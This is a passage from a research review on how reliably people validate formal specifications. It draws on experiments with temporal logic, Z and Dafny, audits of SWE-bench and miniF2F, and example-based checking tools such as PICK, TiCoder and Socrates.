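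Keywords that look like English also caused errors. The 2021 class used a language in which `after(Red)` means that red is on in the next state. Some students wrote `Red after (not Red)`, as they would in English. The tool treated the space before `after` as "and", so one student's formula required the red light to be both on and off in the same state, which no system can satisfy. The board that maintains the language agreed to change the rule.

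Reading went better than writing partly because English lets people be vague. A person can translate `Red until Green` as "red is on until green is on" without knowing whether green must ever come on, and a marker has no grounds for calling that wrong. Greenman and colleagues added the questions about runs partly to expose such gaps. Someone writing a formula has to decide on every operator, and for the student groups a program checked whether the formula was logically equivalent to the right answer. The two tasks also used different questions, and Greenman and colleagues leave open whether reading is easier in general.

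After working out what a formula means, an approver also has to compare it with what they want and look for anything missing. So the 15% to 24% who gave a wrong translation are probably the minimum share of similar people who would make mistakes reviewing similar formulas.

### Everyday reasoning in formal notation

The older evidence comes from Z, a notation that uses sets and logic to describe a system's state and describes each operation by the values before and after it. In the late 1990s, Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot tested whether people trained in Z reason about it more logically than the general public reasons about ordinary language (*Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*). They ran four experiments with 120 people, mostly university staff, who had used Z for an average of 4.6 years.

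The experiment that they report in most detail had 40 participants and dealt with "if … then" statements. One task showed an operation with this rule, in which the prime marks a value after the operation:

```
(shape = circle) => (colour' ≠ blue)
shape' = shape
```

If the colour is not blue afterwards, nothing follows about what the shape was before, because a square may also end up red. In the hardest tasks of this type, up to 45% of participants wrongly concluded that the shape was a circle. Participants were right 98% of the time on the simplest inference, from "if p then q" and p to q, and between 73% and 85% of the time on the other three kinds.

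The Dafny contract for `common` requires that if a value is in the result, it occurs in both lists. Anyone who also reads this "if" backwards will believe that every shared value must be in the result, and will miss that a function returning an empty list satisfies the contract. Nobody seems to have tested whether people misread Dafny this way, but the mistake is common enough in Z to make it likely.

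Meaningful names helped in this experiment, where participants got 90% right when the rules were about things like a library or a nuclear reactor, compared with 79% for colours and shapes. In the other three experiments, though, the group with abstract material did better on many tasks. Siu and colleagues, summarising this research, explain that realistic content led people to reason informally about the real thing a specification described. Such reasoning would help when the specification agrees with common sense, but it would hurt a reviewer, who is looking for the places where the two differ.

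Loomes and Vinter (1996), in *Formal methods*, argue that writers can reduce errors by choosing a different but equivalent expression. Vinter and colleagues illustrate this with a missile system, using a statistical model fitted to their participants' answers. One rule is that if the missile is not at its target, the report is "miss". A reader told that the report is "hit" must conclude that the missile is at its target. The model predicts that an expert would do so 96% of the time, and a novice about 60% of the time if the names are single letters. If the rule is instead that a report of "hit" means the missile is at its target, and the names are meaningful, the predictions rise to 99.5% for the expert and 97% for the novice. The model accounts for 18% of the variation in the answers, so the gain needs a direct test.

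### A more favourable result, and a shared blind spot

Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014), in *Formal Specification Comprehension*, found that students can learn to understand the specification language Z with modest training. They gave 25 students at the University of Klagenfurt an untimed multiple-choice test about two months into a course on specification. The students answered 89% of questions correctly on Z's symbols and functions, 79% on implications and 63% on operations whose description was incomplete. They had little trouble with a single implication (83%) or the equivalent form with "not" and "or", but accuracy fell to 66% when one implication was nested inside another.

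These results support the claim that people can learn the notation quickly. They give much less support for relying on such readers to approve specifications, because the students scored lowest on questions that depended on what a specification leaves out. In Z, if an operation's description doesn't determine a variable's new value, that value can be anything. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer think that the students read the description like a program, in which a variable keeps its value until something changes it. For example, if an operation for adding a book to a library doesn't mention the list of loans, many readers would assume that the loans stay as they are, but a program that deletes them all would meet the specification.

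Some of the students who wrote temporal logic for Greenman and colleagues made the same assumption. It appeared in two notations and at two universities, so people probably bring the habit from programming. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer recommend that an operation's description cover every case. A practitioner at Praxis, a company that used formal methods, similarly advised in an interview for Snook's doctoral thesis, *Exploring the Barriers to Formal Specification* (2001), that it can be better to state what an operation changes, even where an invariant already implies it.

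Snook interviewed people at five companies, who generally thought that software engineers have no real difficulty understanding formal notation and that the hard part is writing it. To test this, he gave 36 second-year computing students either a Z specification of vehicles moving along roads or a Java program with the same structure and behaviour, both without comments. The students described in their own words what the system did. Snook marked the descriptions without knowing which version each student had read, giving one mark for each point they mentioned out of a possible 22.

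The Z group's average was 6% below the Java group's, which Snook regards as little or no difference. With 18 people in each group, the experiment could not rule out a moderate difference. Both groups also scored low, with a median of 8 marks out of 22 for Java, which suggests that these students described the Z specification about as incompletely as they described the code. The marking counted only what students got right, so it could not show how often they believed something false about the system.

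### What training changes

People who know more formal logic make fewer mistakes. In the capture-the-flag experiment, familiarity with formal methods had a positive correlation of only 0.28 with scores, which corresponds to about 8% of the variation. Among Greenman and colleagues' participants, those who were researchers made about a third fewer errors than the students when reading formulas and about 40% fewer when writing them. Among Vinter and colleagues' participants, self-rated expertise was the strongest predictor of a correct answer, ahead of the type of inference and the wording.

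The amount of training needed is less clear. According to Siu and colleagues' summary of Vinter's research, years of experience predicted accuracy, while short courses helped people read a specification but not interpret it correctly. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer's students did reasonably well after two months. Both findings could hold if people learn the symbols quickly but take longer to develop the habit of asking what a specification leaves open.

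These studies all compare people who chose to study logic with people who did not, or people who had spent more time in the field with people who had spent less. People who find logic easy are more likely to stay, so the studies probably overstate how much a course would help the average programmer. None of them assigned training at random, which would settle the question.

Training did not make people's confidence a better sign of whether they were right. The 13 participants in the capture-the-flag experiment who were familiar with formal methods were very confident, and equally so whether they were right or wrong. The others were slightly less confident when they were wrong, but the difference was too small to be useful. The two groups also did not differ significantly in how often they gave each of the three answers, although with 13 people in one group, the experiment could have detected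 only a large difference.

Siu and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for why expertise helps so little, which is that formal methods courses mostly teach people to construct rules, whereas validation requires finding ways around them. They suggest borrowing from the training of auditors, quality assurance staff and some lawyers, who practise this skill. Nobody seems to have tried such training with specifications.

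### Contracts in Dafny, Verus and similar languages

Apparently no published controlled experiment has measured how accurately people judge contracts in Dafny, Verus (a verifier for Rust) or Lean. This is a serious gap because these are the languages in which researchers most often propose that a model write the contract and a person approve it. The closest experiment on judging postconditions, by Kaufman and Murali, used Python. Dafny contracts rely heavily on "for every" and "implies", so readers would probably make the same mistakes with them that people make with Z and temporal logic.

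Several studies are related to this question but do not answer it. *SpecSyn* (2026) describes a system that writes contracts for C programs. For its evaluation, 17 graduate students trained in the contract language rated contracts from 1 to 5 on how well they captured what the program was meant to do. The ratings for SpecSyn's contracts did not differ significantly from those for the reference contracts. The two sets may have been equally good, or the students may have been unable to tell good contracts from slightly faulty ones.

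In the usability study in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*, seven master's students with six weeks' experience in Dafny added contracts and loop invariants to small programs. They succeeded in 86% of the tasks for which they had an AI tool. Each program came with test assertions that Dafny could prove only if the contract was right, so accepting a bad contract from the tool would have led to a failed proof. The study did not measure how well students could judge a contract by reading it.

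*SaltBench* (2026) includes a test of whether a reader can tell from a Lean file if a given output meets the task's specification. The reader was Google's Gemini model, not a person, and it answered every scored question correctly.

In another related study, *Do AI assistants help students write formal specifications?*, Capozucca, Yampolskyi and colleagues (2025) studied 16 volunteers from a course in Luxembourg, six in 2023 and ten in 2024. The students had spent seven weeks learning B, a method for specifying a system as an abstract machine with state variables, invariants and operations. They wrote one specification without AI and later a similar one with ChatGPT, whose suggestions they had to judge. Two instructors graded both.

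| Year | Average grade without ChatGPT | Average grade with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 78% | 60% |
| 2024 | 73% | 71% |

ChatGPT did not help students write specifications, and those who said it contributed little to their result wrote better ones. Their ratings of its help are more relevant to how accurately people read specifications. In 2023, students who failed thought it was good at writing state variables, while those who passed thought it was poor. The weakest students may have been the least able to see what was wrong with its suggestions.

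This is weak evidence. Six and ten students are very few, and everybody used ChatGPT on the later task, so a harder assignment could also have lowered the grades. Stronger students may also have needed less help. The free versions of ChatGPT at the time ran GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4. Current models write far better specifications, so copying from one would lower a student's grade much less today. But when the suggestions are usually right, a student gets less practice at noticing the wrong ones.

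*Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) proposes a direct test in which software engineers answer comprehension questions about five specifications, on subjects such as a router's access rules, each written in both Lean and another logical system. The engineers would know neither system, and language models from two companies would answer the same questions. Each pair of specifications would come with one question that the specification does not answer, to expose readers who fill in gaps from their own expectations. A control specification would contain one deliberately wrong clause, to catch readers who answer from memory instead of from the page.

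## Do wrong specifications get past expert reviewers in real projects?

Most participants in the experiments spent no more than a minute or two on each item and had no use for the specification afterwards. Reviewers in real projects usually have more time and more reason to care. In several cases, auditors later checked specifications that such reviewers had approved, and they found faults every time. The number of faults they found depends heavily on which specifications they chose.

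### The tests in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench measures how well language models fix real software. Its tasks come from issues (bug reports and feature requests) that the maintainers of 12 open-source Python projects have resolved. A model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. The tests used to check its change come from the maintainers' own fix, and the model doesn't see them. These tests act as the specification, and the maintainers approved them when they merged the fix.

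OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example of a flawed test. An issue in scikit-learn, a machine learning library, reports that a function ignores its `copy` argument. The maintainers decided to retire the argument, and their test requires a warning with the exact wording they chose in a discussion that the AI model being evaluated never sees, so almost any other sensible fix fails.

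To remove such tasks, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks drawn at random from the benchmark. Each developer first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labelled. Three developers then separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how badly the issue was underspecified and how far the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped the task if any of them gave a rating of 2 or 3. The form had no rating for tests that a wrong solution could easily pass, so developers had to report these on their own initiative, in a free-text field for other serious problems.

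The developers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for unfair tests and 38.3% for vague descriptions. OpenAI dropped 68.3% of the tasks in total, which it thought was probably more than necessary. It used 500 of the remaining tasks to build SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability.

The second review, in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), covered the 138 of the 500 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The reviewers found a serious fault in the tests or the description of 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). The tests for 49 tasks required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. The tests for another 26 checked functionality that the description never mentioned,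 in one case because the maintainers had fixed three issues at once and the task described only one of them.

One of the faulty tasks asks for a change to pylint, a tool that checks Python code, so that it reads type hints when it draws diagrams. The maintainers' fix happened to include a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails before any test runs. This is much the same fault as the exact wording in scikit-learn. OpenAI had asked the reviewers to look for this kind of fault, but none of the three marked it as serious. The tests match the maintainers' fix perfectly, so to catch the fault a reviewer has to think of a different correct fix, much as the programmers who judged `common` had to think of a repeated value.

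The 59.4% figure overstates the share for the whole set, because tasks that a strong model keeps failing are the most likely to have tests that nobody could pass. If the other 362 tasks had no faults, the share would be 16%. The true figure may be much higher, because models sometimes pass unfair tests from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of these needed a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description didn't mention. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered roughly which version of the Django web framework had introduced the parameter.

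The research group Epoch AI estimated a lower share of flawed tasks, 5% to 10%, mainly because the projects' maintainers had merged every fix and three annotators had checked every task. But the audit gives reason to doubt these earlier approvals.

The 2026 audit was unlikely to find weak tests, because it examined tasks that o3 kept failing, and tests that accept wrong solutions make a task easier. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a wider search of SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark that OpenAI had recommended as the replacement. An automated filter checked the 731 public tasks and models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 tasks. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and the reviewers judged 249 to be broken, or 34% of the benchmark. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the problem they named most often was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete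 fix could pass. AI agents that examined the same tasks gave this label to only 4.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro.

### Dafny contracts that two reviewers labelled strong

In *Towards AI-Assisted Synthesis of Verified Dafny Methods* (2024), Misu, Lopes and colleagues had GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 write Dafny methods for simple programming tasks. A method without postconditions verifies trivially, so two of the researchers read every verified method and labelled its postconditions strong (capturing the possible outputs precisely), weak or wrong.

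The two reviewers had experience with Dafny and had spent about 220 hours writing 50 verified solutions by hand for the same project. They labelled the methods independently and agreed almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.94 (1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance agreement). They then reached a consensus on the methods they had labelled differently. GPT-4 produced 114 verified methods with the best prompt, and the reviewers labelled 103 of them strong.

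Lahiri later checked these labels with the method described earlier, in which Dafny tries to prove a contract for a correct output and then for altered ones. The published set had 153 contracts, 103 from GPT-4 and 50 written by hand. His tool could handle 64 of the 153. These were not chosen for looking suspicious, though they probably lean towards the simpler contracts. The scores agreed with the labels for the large majority, but at least three contracts labelled strong turned out to be weak.

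One of the three is the shared-elements contract that the Dafny version of `common` is based on. An "implies" statement is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false, so the contract's `==>` clause holds even for shared values that the result leaves out. Replacing `==>` with `<==>`, which requires both sides to be true or both false, makes the contract reject such results.

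The second contract was for a method that removes from one array every element that occurs in another. It had the same one-way implication and needs the same repair.

The third was for a method that finds the largest difference between any two elements of a list. In simplified form, the contract said:

```
ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < |a| && 0 <= j < |a|
    ==> a[i] - a[j] <= diff
```

For the list [1, 4], the right answer is 3, but 1,000 also satisfies this clause because it is larger than every difference. The contract also needs to require that some pair of elements differs by exactly `diff`. Misu and colleagues' paper introduces Dafny with a similar example, a method that finds the smallest element of an array. Its contract requires both that no element is smaller than the result and that the result is one of the elements. The people who labelled the third contract therefore probably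 knew enough to see the gap. They also agreed with each other so often that both very likely missed it. A high kappa shows that two reviewers judge contracts similarly, but they can still make the same mistakes.

Lahiri's check also found tests that rejected right answers. Three contracts labelled strong were correct but failed their tests because the researchers had miscopied the tests from Python, for example writing 31 where the original had 32. (Lahiri's 2026 article gives the number of such contracts as two.)

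The three weak contracts are about 5% of the 64, and that is a minimum, because the tool tried at most five altered outputs for each test. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, a 2026 blog post, reports a higher figure from property-based testing, which generates many inputs and checks a stated property on each. This method flagged around 10% of the human-written specifications in widely cited benchmarks of verified programs as too weak. Some of the flags may be mistaken, but the researchers who published those specifications had good reason to get them right.

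### Specifications of verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems much larger than the small problems in benchmarks. Each has tens of thousands of lines of code and a machine-checked proof, and keeps copies of the same data on several servers. The developers of each system wrote its specifications and vouched for them.

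Fonseca and colleagues chose these three systems because they were the state of the art, although all were research prototypes. Over more than eight months, they read the code and specifications, simulated network and disk failures, and looked for bugs they knew from unverified systems. They found 16 bugs, of which 11 were in the unverified code that connects the proven part to the network and the disk, three in the verification tools, and two in specifications. They found none in the protocols (the rules by which the servers coordinate), where even mature unverified systems have many, so the proofs had helped a lot within the limits of what they covered.

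Both specification bugs made the specifications too weak. IronFleet's specification did not require a server to carry out each request only once. When a reply gets lost, the client sends its request again, and unless the server recognises the repeat, a request to add 1 to a counter adds 2. IronFleet's code did recognise repeats, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, the verifier still accepted the program.

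IronFleet's developers confirmed that their specification did not guarantee that each request takes effect once, but they did not regard this as a mistake. They had known about it, and they understood linearizability, the property they had proved, not to include that guarantee. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. It is debatable whether this was a false approval, since the specification matched what they intended. But people who build on such a system generally expect the guarantee, and Fonseca and colleagues write that its absence had not been obvious to them at first either.

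The other bug was a plain slip. Chapar came with an example in which one client stores a photo and then a post with the text "Uploaded". A second client that sees the post should also see the photo. Its check, rewritten in Python, was:

```
post = get("Post")
if post == "Uploaded":
    photo = get("Photo")
    assert post != ""
```

The assertion tests nothing about the photo, and it cannot fail because the program only reaches it when `post` is "Uploaded". The developers had meant to write `photo != ""` and corrected the assertion after the report.

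Two of the 16 bugs (12.5%) were in the specification, but the share depends on what counts as a specification bug. Fonseca and colleagues define a specification as the properties a system must satisfy together with the assumptions it makes about its environment. All 11 bugs in the connecting code arose because that code did not deliver what the proofs assumed. Chapar's proof, for instance, assumed a network that neither loses nor repeats messages, but its servers communicated by UDP, which can do both. One could blame either the code or the assumptions for these 11 bugs. If one blames the assumptions, 13 of the 16 bugs concern the specification.

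The seven-line experiment also works as a general test. If someone breaks a program on purpose and the proof still succeeds, the specification doesn't cover what they broke. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that automates this test. In *IronSpec* (2024), Goldweber, Yu and colleagues added automatic sanity checks and a method for writing proofs that test a specification. They applied their framework to real verified systems and found specification bugs.

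Goldweber and colleagues write that, until their work, careful manual inspection was the only way to find such bugs. This overlooks the 2017 tool but probably describes practice fairly. For most verified systems built before their work, the only evidence that the specification was right would have been that people had read it.

### Problem statements in formal mathematics

Researchers test theorem-proving models on competition and textbook problems translated into Lean, which checks a proof only against the translation. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) reports a manual check of all 488 problems in miniF2F, a widely used benchmark. The Lean and English statements differed in more than half of the problems, and the researchers corrected over 300 Lean statements. Sixteen problems were impossible to prove as written. Many others were easier than the original, for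 example because the Lean version left out part of the question or covered only non-negative numbers. The researchers used a strict standard, and also objected when the Lean version gave away an answer that contestants had to find. For *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checkers over five benchmarks, including miniF2F, and obtained machine-checked certificates for 398 defects. They warn against reading this as an error rate, because they counted several versions of the same benchmark and half of the defects came from the use of axioms in a single benchmark. Such faults can make models look weaker or stronger than they are. After the researchers repaired 20 unprovable statements, one model went from solving none of them to solving three, and another went from none to two. In the other direction, an AI system "solved" Erdős problem 124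 by proving a weaker version than the mathematician Paul Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed the mistranslation until the system found a trivial proof.

### Why the audits give no rate of false approval

In all these cases, people with the relevant skills had accepted the specifications, and in two of them several reviewers had judged each item independently. Except in miniF2F, where the auditors compared the statements by hand, the faults mostly came to light through evidence beyond the text, such as a model that kept failing, a contract that accepted an altered output, or a proof that still passed after the program was damaged. The kind of evidence also influenced which faults they found, since failing models lead auditors to over-restrictive tests and altered outputs lead them to weak contracts.

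The rate of false approval is the share of wrong specifications that reviewers accept. An audit of approved specifications instead measures the share of them that are wrong, which also depends on how many wrong ones the reviewers received. If 90 of 100 specifications are wrong and reviewers catch 81 of them, the false approval rate is 10%. If the reviewers also accept the ten right ones, 9 of the 19 approved specifications are wrong, so the audit figure would be 47%.

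To calculate the share of faulty specifications that reviewers miss, we also need to know how many they rejected. Of these cases, only SWE-bench Verified has useful figures for both rejected and accepted tasks. The developers' ratings led OpenAI to drop about 1,160 tasks, and the later audit found 82 faulty ones among those it kept. Even if every dropped task was faulty, the reviewers let through 82 of about 1,242 faulty tasks, or 6.6%. The true rate is probably higher, because OpenAI believed that some of the dropped tasks were fine and nobody audited most of the tasks it kept. The figure is also for panels of three, where one objection was enough to reject a task, and a single reviewer would have missed more. The calculation assumes that the audit was right and used the same standard as the original screening, which is only roughly true.

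The other cases don't provide even a minimum. They are also a biased selection, because people tend to audit material that has given them trouble and seldom publish audits that find nothing wrong.

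## Which form of a specification do people judge most accurately?

People judge small concrete cases most accurately, particularly when a tool picks cases on which the possible specifications disagree. The evidence comes from a few experiments that gave similar people the same task in two or more forms. Error rates from separate experiments aren't comparable, because one group judged Python assertions, another invariants and another temporal logic, and the marking differed each time.

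Researchers have compared four forms: the formula or code itself, an explanation in English, a concrete example, and a choice among described behaviours. People's preference for a form is a poor predictor of how accurately they judge it. In the capture-the-flag experiment on temporal logic, participants tended to prefer English text to formulas but judged no more accurately with it.

### Reading a pattern or judging its cases

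A regular expression is a compact pattern that describes a set of strings. Programmers use them to check input such as dates. Prasad, Austen and colleagues, in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, a 2026 conference paper, asked GPT-5 for a pattern that accepts dates in the form dd-mm-yyyy. The answer, which came with a warning that it checked only the structure, was:

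```
^(0[1-9]|1[0-2])-(0[1-9]|[12][0-9]|3[01])-(\d{4})$
```

This pattern puts the month first, since it accepts 01 to 12 before the first hyphen and 01 to 31 after it. It therefore rejects 25-12-2026 and accepts 12-25-2026. A reader checking that the digits and hyphens are in place can easily miss the swapped order, but almost anyone who wanted dd-mm-yyyy would see that 25-12-2026 should be valid. When the researchers asked for a pattern that also checks whether the date exists, GPT-5 wrote one about four times as long that accepts "15" alone as a date.

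PICK, the tool that Prasad and colleagues built, lets people judge a pattern through example strings. The user describes the pattern in English, and a language model writes about four candidates by default. PICK finds strings that some candidates accept and others reject, and shows them two at a time. The user accepts or rejects each string, or marks it "unsure".

When a person accepts a string, PICK counts a vote for every candidate that accepts it and a vote against every candidate that doesn't. When the person rejects a string, PICK counts a vote against the candidates that accept it but no vote for the others, so a candidate can't win just because the others were dropped. PICK drops a candidate after two votes against it. The last one left wins if it has at least one vote for it.

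In the researchers' example, a user wants a pattern for Unix file paths, and the model writes four candidates, R1 to R4. The user then makes four decisions:

| Path | Decision | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/a/a` | accept | for | against | against | for |
| `../a/` | accept | against | for | against | for |
| `/a` | accept | for | against | already out | for |
| `//` | reject | against | no vote | already out | no vote |

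The user's decisions on the first pair of paths eliminate R3, and those on the second pair eliminate R1 and R2. R4 agrees with all four decisions, so it is chosen without the user having to read a pattern.

PICK requires two votes against a candidate before dropping it because people make mistakes. In pilot studies, it dropped a candidate after one, and many participants eliminated every candidate, including the right one. Requiring two votes reduced the share who did this by 27% on average.

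PICK works only for languages in which a program can decide whether two candidates mean the same thing and can generate cases where they differ. These include regular expressions, linear temporal logic, and access-control policies with a limited number of people and resources. Python code and most Dafny contracts don't qualify, because no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs, or two formulas with "for every" over unlimited values, are equivalent.

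### How well PICK worked

Prasad and colleagues tested PICK on crowdworkers with programming experience. For regular expressions and access policies, they divided participants into groups of 50. The control group read the candidates and either chose one, answered that none was right, or said they were unsure. The other two groups judged cases in PICK, one with the candidates visible and one with them hidden. The figures are the percentage of participants who ended with the right result.

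| Task | Read the candidates | Judged cases, candidates visible | Judged cases, candidates hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words made of a and b | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| 24-hour times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Dates | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Accounting policy | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Grading policy | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Technology policy | 46% | 60% | 64% |

Averaged over the seven tasks, 42% of the readers were right, compared with 64% and 69% of the people in the two PICK groups, who judged cases. Both PICK groups did significantly better than the readers on the words, the dates and the accounting policy. On the times and the grading policy, only one PICK group did. The differences on the variable names and the technology policy could be due to chance.

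Some readers missed an error that a single example would have exposed. The words task asked for strings of a and b, at least two letters long, with a b in every even position. The right pattern is `((a|b)b)+(a|b)?`, but 19 of the 50 readers chose `((a|b)b)+`, which rejects valid strings of odd length, such as aba.

None of the candidates for the dates task was right, though participants didn't know this in advance. Only 26% of the readers noticed, while 70% and 66% of the participants in the two PICK groups correctly eliminated every candidate. The most popular wrong choice, again picked by 19 readers, has the month lengths the wrong way round, so it accepts 04/31/2026 and rejects 01/31/2026. None of the 13 readers who said they regularly use or write regular expressions got both the words and the dates right.

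An access-control policy sets out who may do what to which resource. The grading policy covers requests by faculty, students and teaching assistants to view or grade assignments. A case is a single request, such as a teaching assistant asking to grade a submitted assignment. A reader of the policy can easily forget that a teaching assistant may also be a student. For each task, Prasad and colleagues made three wrong policies from a correct one: one that permits more requests, one that permits fewer, and one that wrongly permits some and wrongly refuses others. The experiment therefore covers both weak and over-restrictive specifications, which few of the experiments with programmers do. Readers who chose a wrong policy mostly picked the one that was too permissive or the one that was too strict.

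PICK also changed how people failed. In the access-policy study, participants who judged cases were two to four times as likely as readers to eliminate every candidate. Prasad and colleagues didn't test this difference for significance because they hadn't planned the comparison. If the difference is real, it's an advantage, because someone left with no policy knows to try again, while someone with a slightly wrong policy may not discover the error for months.

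Hiding the candidates did not significantly change accuracy. But in the regular-expression study, 44 of the 50 people in each PICK group said that seeing the list was useful or would have been useful.

Prasad and colleagues compared 50 crowdworkers, whom they did not expect to know temporal logic, with trained people from two earlier studies of misconceptions about it. All of them worked on the same three requirements for a panel of coloured lights. The crowdworkers never saw a formula. They looked at pictures of runs and judged whether each run met the requirement, and their judgments were used to choose among the formulas the trained people had written, including the wrong ones. The crowdworkers reached the right formula in 56% of attempts (84 of 150), while the trained people had written it in 43% (104 of 240) in one study and 44% (59 of 134) in the other.

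The crowdworkers outperformed the trained people most clearly on the requirement that red be on in exactly one state. Many of the trained people's formulas let the light flash repeatedly, a mistake that is hard to see in the formula but obvious in a picture of a light flashing twice. The differences on the other two requirements were not significant.

The trained people had to write a formula, while the crowdworkers only had to select one from a set that contained the right answer, so the results don't compare two ways of judging. The crowdworkers' results do suggest that people can validate a formula in a notation they can't read. Crowdworkers who reached the right formula judged a median of 8 cases when there were three candidates, 16 when there were seven, and 14 when there were nine.

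There are other reasons for caution about PICK. The readers could not run anything, whereas a programmer at work could try a pattern on a few strings. Prasad and colleagues did not report how long people took, so the PICK groups may have done better partly because they spent longer. The policies were the size of textbook examples, though larger ones would probably favour PICK, because a policy with hundreds of roles is much harder to read while a single request stays short. About a third of the participants still got the wrong result with PICK, even on questions as simple as which strings are valid variable names.

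### Marking an answer or supplying it

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) also ran a user study of TiCoder, the system that turns proposed tests into yes-or-no questions, in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*. They gave 15 programmers, six from industry and nine from universities, three small Python tasks each. In each task, the programmer had to pick the correct program out of five, where the other four had bugs made by GPT-3.5. Each programmer used a different assistant for each task.

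The basic assistant only listed the five programs. The pass/fail assistant first showed two tests, and the programmer marked whether each should pass. The third assistant showed only each test's input, and the programmer supplied the output. The last two assistants, both versions of TiCoder, then removed the programs that didn't match the programmer's answers.

| | Programs only | Tests marked pass or fail | Outputs supplied |
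|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Cognitive load (0 to 100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

Cognitive load, the programmers' own rating of how demanding the task was, fell significantly with both versions of TiCoder. The gain in right answers was significant only for the pass/fail version, and the differences in time were not significant. Each percentage comes from about 15 answers, so changing two answers would move it by about 13 points.

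The study measured how well people chose a program, and marking tests was only part of making that choice. TiCoder also shortened the list of programs, usually to three or four, and gave the programmer tests to run on them. The tests also made the task easier to talk about. When a task asked for the largest product of an "increasing contiguous subsequence", a programmer without tests had to make up an example before they could phrase a question about it, while programmers with TiCoder could point to a test.

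In one task in the study by Fakhoury and colleagues, the function had to return the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list [1, 2, 4, 6], the answer is 0. Everyone who saw a test with the answer 0 correctly said it should pass. When people had to supply the answer themselves, half gave 0 and half gave 3. In another task, one test was wrong because it treated "Hello_world" as lowercase letters joined by an underscore. Everyone who saw this test rejected it, but one of the five people who had to supply the answer got it wrong.

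The missing-number result suggests that recognising a right answer is easier than producing one. But Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people may have agreed with 0 because it was on the screen. They might also have approved a test that wrongly expected 3, and the study can't rule this out because nobody saw that test. IntelliTest also filled in the outputs of its tests, and the students who judged them accepted about a third of the wrong ones. Asking people to supply the output themselves avoids suggesting an answer and exposes misreadings that a yes-or-no question may hide, but it takes more work.

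In their large-scale evaluation of TiCoder, Fakhoury and colleagues used a reference solution instead of people to answer every question, so the results don't reflect the risk that someone misjudges a test and removes correct programs. With one answer, the share of HumanEval problems on which GPT-4's top-ranked program was correct rose from 61% to 76% for pass/fail answers and to 81% for supplied outputs. The researchers call these figures an upper bound. In the user study, however, programmers gave fewer correct answers when they supplied outputs than when they marked tests. The simulation can't show whether people find one kind of question harder than the other, because its answers are always correct.

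### Choosing among described behaviours

Examples aren't always easy to judge. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a user named Alice who wants a program that blurs every face in her photos except her own. She edits one photo as an example, but the result also fits other rules, such as blurring everyone who isn't smiling. Earlier systems would ask her to edit another photo that distinguishes between the rules. That photo might show a crowd, and labelling every face in it would be slow and error-prone.

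Socrates, a system built by Barnaby and colleagues, instead describes a photo in words. The photo contains Alice, who is blonde and smiling, a smiling person who isn't blonde, and a blonde person who isn't smiling. Alice then chooses who should stay unblurred: only Alice, Alice and one of the others, or none of these. For a program that transforms tables, a question might be what to return when a user appears in several rows, and the options might be one row per user, one per user and date, or one per original record.

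Each question combines a precondition, which describes a class of inputs, with several postconditions that exclude one another. A good question eliminates many candidate programs whichever option the user picks:

```
share surely eliminated = 1 - (candidates behind the most popular option / all candidates)
```

If ten candidates split into groups of 4, 3 and 3, any answer eliminates at least 6 of them, so the score is 0.6. Socrates weighs this score against the length of the question, because longer conditions are harder to understand. TiCoder uses a similar idea and ranks tests higher when about half of the programs pass them.

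Barnaby and colleagues tested Socrates, which asks users questions to find the program they intend, on tasks involving tables, JSON data, image editing and image search. Users answered its questions 38% more accurately than those of earlier methods, which mostly ask for labelled inputs. Socrates found the intended program in every task, while earlier methods failed on up to 36% of them.

This doesn't contradict the PICK results, because PICK users only accept or reject a short string, while Alice would have to produce the complete correct output for a large input. Database queries can also be hard to judge by example, and Prasad and colleagues left them out of PICK because judging a query's result often means checking it against the underlying tables. Participants using APEL, an earlier system for queries, found it hard to assess results that involved totals and other calculations, even with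 small databases. The advantage of examples therefore depends on their being small enough to judge without looking anything up.

The answer to a multiple-choice question also applies to every input in the class, while an example covers only one. Such a question could have exposed the faulty postcondition for `common`, which 90% of the programmers who saw it accepted. It could have asked how often a shared value should appear in the result if `l1` contains it twice, with the options once, twice and not at all. Choosing "once" would have eliminated the faulty postcondition, which in that situation holds only if the value is missing from the result.

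A general option can hide details. For example, "one row per user" leaves open which of a user's rows to keep. Socrates also uses a language model to word the options, so a mistranslation could mislead the user, as it could in any explanation.

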